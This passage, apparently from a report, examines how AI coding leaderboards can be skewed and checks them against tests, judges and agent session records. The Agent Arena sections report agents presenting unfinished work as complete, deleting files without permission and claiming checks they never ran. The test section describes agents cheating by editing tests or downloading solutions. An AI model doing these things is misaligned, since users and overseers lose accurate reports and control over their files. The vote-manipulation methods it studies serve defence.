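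- **Favoured developers.** Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Equal permission is still worth less to a developer that doesn't know about it.
- **A hidden policy.** Arena's rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. However, Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the rules had not made this clear.
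- **Training on Arena data.** Arena noted that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and a model judge, so it did not measure a gain in human votes. This is a fair objection.
- **Sampling.** Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said that it did so to give users a better experience.

### Llama 4 and the rules since

Earlier in April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, although users found it worse than some models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta may have used a version "optimized for conversationality" that the public couldn't get. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and added the public version to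 the leaderboard. More votes would not have corrected the ranking, because the version being scored was not the public one.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Developers must also keep their models available for at least 30 days. An earlier version of the policy, dated 30 April 2026, let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, but the current text doesn't mention this option.

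Arena has adopted only some of the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those of private variants | Developers receive private results and can withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer | Several variants allowed, as far as capacity permits |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such quota |
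| Sample the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list since June 2025 |

Arena's main protection against lucky scores is to label a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes after release. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to require 2,000 new votes when a developer had tested more than ten variants. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

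New votes do less to correct an inflated score if the votes from private testing still count. If a model has 2,000 votes from private testing and gets 2,000 more after release, half of the inflation remains. An arena can remove it at once by scoring the released model only on new votes. Hays and colleagues make this a condition for private testing to be harmless.

### Entering copies openly

A developer can also benefit from luck without private testing, by entering several copies of a model and counting on the luckiest to rank highest. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters three copies, there are 12 entries and its chance rises to 25%.

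Hays and colleagues simulated the effect of adding one to five copies of each model in turn. They treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and generated artificial votes for every pair. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair, including Coding, because chance has more influence on small samples. Models in a tight cluster of scores gained the most places.

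An operator could easily refuse an identical copy of a model if they could recognise it. But a developer could instead enter two nearly identical versions from the same training run, and the operator often can't inspect a proprietary model to check.

### Manipulating votes, prompts and entries

Voters can also cheat if they recognise an anonymous model by its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues identified most of the models they tested with over 95% accuracy. They then used 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena to simulate an attacker who votes for one model whenever it appears and skips all other battles.

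Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 dishonest votes. Moving a top-five model by one place often took fewer than 1,000, though moving the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. Lifting a model in 129th place by four places took only 381, partly because it had few votes already. The attacker also has to wait for the right model to appear, so the 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts, or 66 per vote, which gives the operator a pattern to look for. The researchers reported the problem to the Chatbot Arena team in August 2024, and the team knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard in this way.

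Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested a wider range of methods offline, on about 100,000 chat votes covering 55 models.

| Method | Amount added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Prompts that suit the model | Up to 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Copies of another model | Up to 10 copies | 15 places |
| Copies, then prompts | Both of the above | 45 places |

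The gain of 45 places is an extreme case. Only nine models rose by more than ten places under the combined method, and adding copies alone usually raised a model by one to seven places. But dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total could move many models up two or three places.

Votes between two other models can also help a favoured model by lowering the ratings of its strongest rivals. Choosing prompts can shift the ranking even without dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model did best and added more battles in that language, keeping the real results. Adding as few as 500 battles could change a model's rank.

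Adding entries can change a Bradley–Terry ranking because the ranking depends on which opponents are in the arena. Suppose B beats A in 55% of their battles, A beats C in 70%, and B beats C in 65%. With equal numbers of battles per pair, B ranks above A because its average win rate is 60% and A's is 57.5%. Adding two more copies of C raises A's average to 63.8% and B's to 62.5%, so A ranks above B. Arena's equal weighting of pairs doesn't prevent this, because each copy creates new pairs.

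### Why code leaderboards are more exposed

None of these studies manipulated votes on running programs. Singh and colleagues studied chat and image questions, the two vote-manipulation studies used chat votes, and Hays and colleagues generated artificial votes from Arena's scores, including its scores for coding chats. The closest evidence from code votes comes from the removal test, where dropping 18 votes swapped WebDev Arena's top two models.

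Code leaderboards nevertheless appear to be easier targets. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the number of votes needed for a given gain rose roughly in proportion to the total. Applying their 2% figure to other leaderboards gives a rough comparison, though most of these have vote totals outside the range they tested.

| Leaderboard | Total votes | 2% of the total |
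|---|---|---|
| BigCodeArena | 4,731 | 95 |
| Copilot Arena | 11,604 | 232 |
| Code Arena, June 2026 | 391,241 | 7,800 |
| Arena's text leaderboard | Over 5 million | Over 100,000 |

A new model's score is easier to manipulate than these totals suggest, because it depends mainly on votes in that model's own battles. If a model has won half of 2,000 battles, about 120 extra wins would raise its score by 20 points, roughly the gap between third and ninth place on Code Arena in November. A model with 25,000 votes would need about 1,500 extra wins for the same gain.

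Code Arena's format slows down mass voting, because an attacker has to wait while two models build an app and then open both previews before voting. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that coding prompts were among the most useful for telling models apart.

### Checking voters

No defence can stop someone who pays many real people to vote, so Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack:

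cost = (N / m) · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

Here N is the number of actions (prompts or votes), m is the number allowed per account, and c_account and c_action are the costs of an account and an action. The last term is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the model, which was about $440 in their experiment and would be almost the whole cost without defences.

Requiring a login tied to a phone number or an established social media account raises c_account. Rate limits lower m, so the attacker needs more accounts. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the 206,000 prompts in the example above would require 2,060 accounts. A CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop automated programs, raises c_action. Rejecting repeated prompts or giving them less weight also raises c_action, because the attacker must then learn to recognise the model's answer to each new prompt. Huang, Nasr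 and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 for the whole attack. Restricting repeated prompts would not deter a developer that can recognise its own model's answers by a hidden marker built into them.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and its developers worked with the researchers to add logins and CAPTCHAs. Logins may change who votes and what they ask for, since some people share less once they have identified themselves.

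Operators can also compare each person's votes with what the existing scores predict. A voter who always favours one model and chooses at random in other battles soon stands out. A cleverer attacker can look normal by following the public ranking in those other battles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore tested publishing slightly altered scores, so that operators could detect anyone who copied them. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the public ranking less accurate.

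Fleisig and colleagues add that an arena should stop people from viewing many battles without voting, since attackers gain most when they can wait for a particular model to appear. They also suggest looking for voters whose choices nearly always help the same model. Both checks work better with verified accounts, but an attack spread over many people would still be hard to detect.

### Limiting entries

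A cap on entries per developer reduces the benefit of both private variants and open copies. But it can exclude useful entries, because an arena may have good reason to list one model with several reasoning settings or in different harnesses.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule that needs no cap and no way to recognise copies. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. If a model then scores higher than any model its developer ranked above it, the arena lowers its score to the lowest score among those models. For example, if a developer enters two copies and ranks copy 1 first, and copy 1 scores 1750 while copy 2 scores 1765, the arena lowers copy 2 to 1750. If the scores are the other way round, both stay as they are. Either way, the developer's best score is copy 1's, so entering a second copy doesn't give the developer another chance at a lucky high score.

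The rule can hurt honest developers. An unlucky score for a company's flagship would also lower the standing of its smaller open-weight model, which may be competing for first place among open models. A company might therefore misreport its order. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule only when two models' confidence intervals overlap, so that it no longer applies once there are enough votes to separate them.

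### Weighting prompts and wins

Reweighting votes so that each group of prompts counts for a fixed share of the score also protects against prompts chosen to favor a model. If a model's supporters submit many requests for games, the extra battles make its result for games more precise but don't give games more weight.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving all groups equal weight, but this could let an attacker shift the ranking with very few votes in a small group. If 100,000 battles covered 40 languages, a language with only 20 battles would get a fortieth of the total weight, so each of its votes would count 125 times as much as it would if all votes were weighted equally. Weighting groups by expected use and requiring a minimum number of votes in each would be safer.

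To protect against added entries, Fleisig and colleagues ranked the models by their head-to-head results and gave more weight to wins by the stronger ones. A win by the model in place r counts as

w = (1 − β) + β / r

where β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0, all wins count equally. At β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth as 0.325. Copies of a weak model then have less influence.

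| β | Largest gain from added entries | Average of the models' largest gains | Pairs of models that keep their original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 98.7% |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 97.3% |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 92.6% |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. Setting β = 0.5 lowers both and changes the original ranking less, so it may suit an operator who worries more about routine small gains than about rare large ones. The researchers have not yet tested whether the reweighting also limits the effect of dishonest votes.

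## Checking an arena against tests, automated judges and records of use

Checking whether the voters' favourite model also writes better software requires evidence from outside the arena. This can come from static benchmarks, other arenas, model judges or records of people working with AI agents. Filters, confidence intervals and entry rules can't show it because they work on the arena's own votes.

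### What agreement between two rankings can show

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

A high correlation can hide disagreement about the models that matter most. Suppose two rankings of ten models agree on the bottom five, all very weak, but put the top five in opposite orders. The top five then differ by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 places. The squares of these differences sum to 40, which still gives a Spearman correlation of 0.76. Yet someone choosing among the five good models would find that the best one in the first ranking is the worst of the five in the second.

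A low correlation has several possible causes, and each needs a different check.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The tasks differ | Use the same requests in both evaluations |
| The evaluations reward different qualities | Run automated tests on the programs that people voted on |
| Chance | Split the votes at random, fit a ranking to each half and see how well the two agree |
| One evaluation has a fault | Read the programs of the models whose places differ most |

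Only the last of these causes is a mistake. An arena for web pages and a test of database repairs can rank models differently and both be right.

### Copilot Arena and static benchmarks

Chi and colleagues compared Copilot Arena's ranking of ten models with two rankings from Chatbot Arena and three from static benchmarks. The benchmarks were LiveBench, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, which test code generation in Python. Each had results for at least eight of the ten models.

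| Ranking | Correlation with Copilot Arena | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 0.10 | −0.58 to 0.70 |
| BigCodeBench | −0.15 | −0.72 to 0.55 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.10 | −0.70 to 0.58 |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 0.48 | −0.24 to 0.86 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 0.62 | −0.04 to 0.90 |

The intervals in the last column come from a standard approximation that treats the ten models as a random sample of all models. They would be wider if only eight models were in common. All five intervals overlap, and even the gap between 0.62 and −0.15 could be due to chance. The table is therefore weak evidence that Copilot Arena agrees better with other arenas than with tests.

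Chi and colleagues attribute the low correlations to Copilot Arena's unusual mix of data and tasks. They noticed that smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B, tended to rank higher on the benchmarks, and they suspect that too much training on competition-style problems affects small models most.

Their votes offer some support for this. The kind of task changed the results of more model pairs than any other feature they examined. Qwen did noticeably worse against two of its nine opponents on front-end and back-end work than on algorithm design. It also did worse against three opponents when the surrounding code was long, and against two in languages other than Python.

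Two other findings fit the explanation less well. The benchmarks test only Python, but the programming language hardly affected the results on Copilot Arena. Ordinary chat prompts have even less in common with code completion than Python exercises do, yet Chatbot Arena's overall ranking correlated more strongly with Copilot Arena's than any of the benchmarks did. People may reward qualities that tests don't measure, whatever the task.

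The team's pass rates for filling gaps in code allow a rough check, because the task was close to the one Copilot Arena's users face but automated tests decided the result. Across the nine models covered, the correlation between pass rate and Copilot Arena rank was between 0.27 and 0.43, depending on how the prompt arranged the surrounding code. These correlations are higher than those for the three benchmarks and lower than those for Chatbot Arena, as one would expect if both the tasks and the qualities judged matter. With nine models, though, this could also be chance.

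Copilot Arena's scores are also very close. The gap between the first-place model, DeepSeek Coder, and the last-place model, GPT-4o mini, is equivalent to about 38 points on Arena's scale, so DeepSeek Coder would win only 55% of their battles. The scores are close partly because users usually accept the suggestion shown on top, whichever model wrote it. If this habit shifts the odds equally for every pair, DeepSeek Coder would win about 61% without it.

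The models in fourth to eighth place are within about five points of one another, so their order is mostly chance. But this can't explain correlations near zero, because reversing those five models in one of two identical rankings would lower the correlation only from 1 to 0.76.

Users also preferred longer suggestions. This doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either, because the models stayed in the same broad tiers when Chi and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and response time.

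### Why BigCodeArena and WebDev Arena had different leaders

Votes on code sometimes agree with tests more than Copilot Arena's did. Zhuo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between BigCodeArena and the test-based BigCodeBench. BigCodeArena agreed somewhat better with WebDev Arena (0.50) and with Chatbot Arena's coding category (0.68). These comparisons involve at most ten models, so they are about as uncertain as Copilot Arena's.

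The difference between BigCodeArena and WebDev Arena is easiest to see at the top. Both platforms ranked models from early 2025.

| | BigCodeArena | WebDev Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | o3-mini and o1-mini, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 |
| Requests | 36% web design, the rest mainly problem solving, games and scientific computing | Web apps only, with many sample prompts |
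| Required answer | An explanation and a single-file program in any supported language | A React app inside a set of JSON fields |
| Voters | Visitors and 15 recruited volunteers | Visitors |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 were not on BigCodeArena, so WebDev Arena and BigCodeArena disagree less than they appear to. The clearest reversal is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked above o3-mini on WebDev Arena but below it on BigCodeArena.

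The mix of requests probably does not explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not rank first in BigCodeArena, since counting only web apps would probably not have put it there. Zhuo and colleagues report that o3-mini did well in both React and plain HTML, and that o3-mini, o1-mini and o1 had particularly high win rates on web requests.

The harness is a more plausible explanation for the difference between the two rankings. Arena found that the required JSON format lowered o3-mini-high's score on WebDev Arena by 16 points. If the format lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by less, it would have helped Claude in that ranking. BigCodeArena did not require JSON.

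The number of turns may also affect the ranking. BigCodeArena ranks models using only conversations with at least two turns, and Zhuo and colleagues noticed that users mostly used the later turns to ask for more features. The votes therefore partly reflect how well a model changes an existing program, which could favour different models than votes on the first response alone.

Zhuo and colleagues suspect that WebDev Arena's focus on one web framework, the React-based Next.js, lowered the correlation. When they used only BigCodeArena's results for plain HTML pages, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.68. That is a small change for so few models. If two rankings of ten models are identical, moving one model five places in one of them lowers the correlation by 0.18. Also, if the framework were the reason, BigCodeArena's React results should agree with WebDev Arena at least as well as its HTML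 results do.

An experiment could separate these explanations by sending the same requests through both harnesses and showing the results to the same voters. If o3-mini led in one harness and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the other, the harness would be the cause. If the order stayed the same, the cause would more likely be the requests, the voters or the extra turns.

### AutoCodeArena

A model judge can produce a ranking without waiting months for votes. Zhuo and colleagues built AutoCodeArena for this purpose, using the 600 prompts they had selected from BigCodeArena. It works as follows:

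1. Each model writes a program for every prompt, usually choosing the programming language itself.
2. Isolated containers on the researchers' own computers run the programs, which avoids the delays and usage limits of a remote sandbox service.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares each program with one that GPT-4.1 wrote for the same prompt. For apps with an interface, it sees a screenshot of the opening screen.
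4. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the verdicts into scores, and a bootstrap gives the confidence intervals.

GPT-5 came first by a wide margin, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied for second place.

This removes several of an arena's weaknesses. Every model gets the same prompts and faces the same opponent equally often. Nobody can sway the ranking with fraudulent votes, and other researchers can repeat the procedure.

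The benchmark inherits BigCodeArena's mix of topics and its bias toward single-file programs. Its judge also has less evidence than a voter who uses the app. For example, a screenshot of the opening screen doesn't show that a booking page loses its bookings after a reload.

The judge also makes mistakes. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given execution results, its verdicts matched 62.2% of BigCodeArena's votes. Random errors shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. For example, if a judge reversed a random quarter of all verdicts, a 60% win rate would become 55%. But if the judge is biased toward one model's style and this puts the models in the wrong order, increasing the number of prompts from 600 to 6,000 would not correct it.

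One such weakness is that model judges favor their own answers. Arena reported in September 2026 that they choose these answers 70% more often than people do. Zhuo and colleagues left their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of the ranking for this reason, but they included two newer Claude models, which came second. Using a judge from a different developer would show whether those models benefited from being related to the judge.

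Using a single opponent also makes the benchmark worse at separating the best models as their lead over GPT-4.1 grows. For a model equal to GPT-4.1, 600 verdicts give a win rate of 50 ± 4%, or a score within about 28 points. For a model that wins 90% of the time, the margin on the win rate narrows to ±2.4 percentage points, but the margin on the score widens to about 46 points because the score changes faster with win rate near 100%. The benchmark's developers would therefore need to replace the baseline from time to time.

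### Judges that use the app or learn from votes

A judge can overcome the limits of a screenshot by using the app. Zhuo and colleagues suggested this as future work, and Arena published a study of the idea, called Interaction-as-a-Judge, on 12 November 2026. In the study, AI agents that can operate a computer try out each application and assess it. Such a judge could make a booking, reload the page and check whether the booking is still there.

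Arena also trained a model using interaction alone as the reward, and the model gained 50 Arena points. By the usual formula, that means winning 57% of battles against the earlier version. The gain suggests that apps that work well for an agent also tend to appeal to people, but it doesn't show that an agent would rank a whole field of models in the same order as voters.

According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, its AutoEval scores come from reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. A reward model predicts how much people will like an answer. Arena introduced the scores on 30 July 2026 to give new models a rating while votes accumulate.

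AutoEval scores are useful as forecasts, and Arena could test them by publishing each score before voting starts and comparing it with the later score from votes. They are much less useful as an independent check, because a reward model trained on votes probably won't penalize lost bookings if the voters overlook them. High agreement between AutoEval scores and vote scores would show that the reward model had learned the voters' preferences, including their mistakes.

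### Agent Arena

Arena took a larger step away from pairwise votes in June 2026 with Agent Arena. A user works with one agent, which can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena picks the agent's main model at random and doesn't reveal it. It then looks at how the work went instead of asking for a vote.

The tasks include some that visitors rarely bring to an arena for web apps. Of the 160,480 tasks Arena counted in one week, 17.5% were writing code and 8.9% were debugging it. The rest included research, planning and documents. Since August, users have also been able to connect their own GitHub projects so that an agent can work on existing software.

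Random assignment makes the comparison fair at the start, because each model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. For each signal, such as whether the user confirmed that a task was finished, Arena estimates the effect of a model as

effect = average result with this model − average result with a randomly chosen model

The main score, called net improvement, is the plain average of these effects. If a model is 8 points above average on one signal, 4 on another and 2 on a third, but 2 points below on the fourth, its net improvement is 3. Recent sessions count more than older ones.

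Arena has revised its signals since the launch. The table compares the first version with the one used for the Agent Arena Index of November 2026.

| Signal | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task Completion (formerly Confirmed Success) | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" | Unchanged |
| Praise vs Complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints during a task | Unchanged |
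| Steerability | Whether the agent fixes a mistake after a correction | Every response that Arena can judge, with extra weight on repeated corrections |
| Bash Reliability (formerly Bash Recovery) | How many commands the agent needs to recover from an error | How often its commands fail |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Retired |

Arena changed Steerability on 30 September and Bash Reliability on 12 October because the old versions gave no credit for avoiding mistakes. For example, agent A might make two mistakes in 100 commands and need three attempts to fix each, while agent B makes 20 and fixes each at the first attempt. The old Bash Reliability measure favoured B because B recovered faster. The new one favours A, which has six failed commands, including failed repairs, to B's 20. Arena's help page, updated on 18 November, still describes both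 signals partly in the old way.

The old versions also undid some of the benefit of random assignment. Two models may get equally difficult tasks, but if one makes mistakes only on the hardest, the tasks where it needs correcting will be harder than the other model's. Measuring only what happens after a mistake therefore puts the model that makes fewer mistakes at a disadvantage.

On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) had data on 49 models from 1,793,983 sessions. Claude Opus 5 (High) led with a net improvement of 12.19% at $1.78 per task, and GPT 5.5 (High) reached 7.73% at $0.74. These scores predate the autumn revisions, so they are not comparable with November's.

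### What Agent Arena's signals miss

Task Completion depends on users noticing failures and reporting them. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks, and users confirm half of the successes. If users also report half of agent A's failures, its measured rate is 60%. If agent B's failures are harder to spot and users report only a quarter of them, its measured rate is 75%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the difference arises after the agents start work.

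In its first analysis of Agent Arena, Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete. A user who believes this claim will click "approve" and may even praise the agent. For the same reason, all four signals can miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain.

Arena measures some of this behaviour separately in its Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, which covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. The index counts actions the user had not authorised, claims that misrepresent what the user said, and false reports that a task is complete. Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

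The Alignment Index and Code Arena rank models differently. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models on the Alignment Index. About six weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 was second on Code Arena's front-end list, GPT-6.1 Sol was tenth, and Grok 4.7 was not in the top ten. The comparison is loose because some of the models above them had joined in the meantime. But people voting on a finished web page would have little chance to notice an unauthorised action.

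Equal weighting is another weakness. Bash Reliability makes up a quarter of the November index, although only 41.1% of sessions in Arena's June sample used the command line. Someone who wants working software may not mind a few failed commands, and those failures already lower the score indirectly if they leave the task unfinished or annoy the user.

The platform can also switch to another model mid-session if a response seems likely to fail. This helps the user but makes the session record harder to interpret. Crediting the whole session to the first model would inflate an unreliable model's score with its replacement's work, while dropping such sessions would leave some of the first model's worst failures out of its score. Arena could avoid both problems by counting the switch itself as a failure.

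### Code Arena and a current test-based index

From 16 to 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 led Code Arena's front-end ranking, clearly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT 6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a ranking from the same month that uses benchmarks instead of votes. Version 2.1 of the index is the plain average of three benchmarks, and each agent attempts every task three times.

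| Benchmark | Tasks | The agent's job | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Change a real open-source project | A change that a maintainer would accept |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Complete a technical job on the command line | Passing all the tests |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Explain how existing code works | Meeting every point on a checklist |

These jobs have little in common with building a new web app for a user who judges how it looks and works. Leading both rankings is stronger evidence of general coding ability than leading either one, because the two share neither tasks nor judges. A model that leads only one may just be better at that kind of work.

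The two rankings also treat serious faults differently. FrontierCode gives no credit for a change that fails any essential check. A change that passes them all earns at least 70%, and the remaining 30 points depend on less important checks. Suppose model X passes the essential checks on 90% of tasks and averages 75% on those tasks, while model Y passes them on 70% and averages 95%. Their overall scores are almost equal, at 67.5% and 66.5%. In an arena, voters who didn't notice the faults would probably favour Y for its more polished work.

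Calling the index "test-based" is a slight simplification. In two of the three benchmarks, a language model, GPT-6 Luna, checks answers against the checklists. The third, Terminal-Bench, uses automated tests to decide whether a job is done, and another model looks for cheating.

Cheating is a problem for tests as well as arenas, but in tests the agents can do the cheating, by editing the tests or downloading a published solution. Artificial Analysis gives such attempts a score of zero, as it does errors, timeouts and refusals on safety grounds. Some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, so a cautious model can lose points that it would not lose when building a shop or a game.

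Comparing the two rankings requires matching their entries carefully. Artificial Analysis ranks agents, each a model in a particular harness with particular settings, so the same model can appear several times. The date also matters, because the index began in May 2026 and Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised all three of its original benchmarks by November. A model's August and November rankings therefore come from different tests.

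Claude Fable 5, for example, was first on Code Arena in June 2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older version of that benchmark, it was level with GPT-5.5 when each model ran in its own developer's harness. The tests support Claude Fable 5's place near the top, but not a lead over GPT-5.5.

Comparing test results with Code Arena scores reveals little about the middle of the top ten. The models from third to ninth place in November were so close that chance alone would produce about four-fifths of the variance in their scores. Even a test that measured exactly what voters want would, on average, have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the scores of those seven models, so a low correlation would be almost no evidence that voters and tests disagree. It is much more useful to check whether tests reproduce the clear gap between the top two models and the rest.
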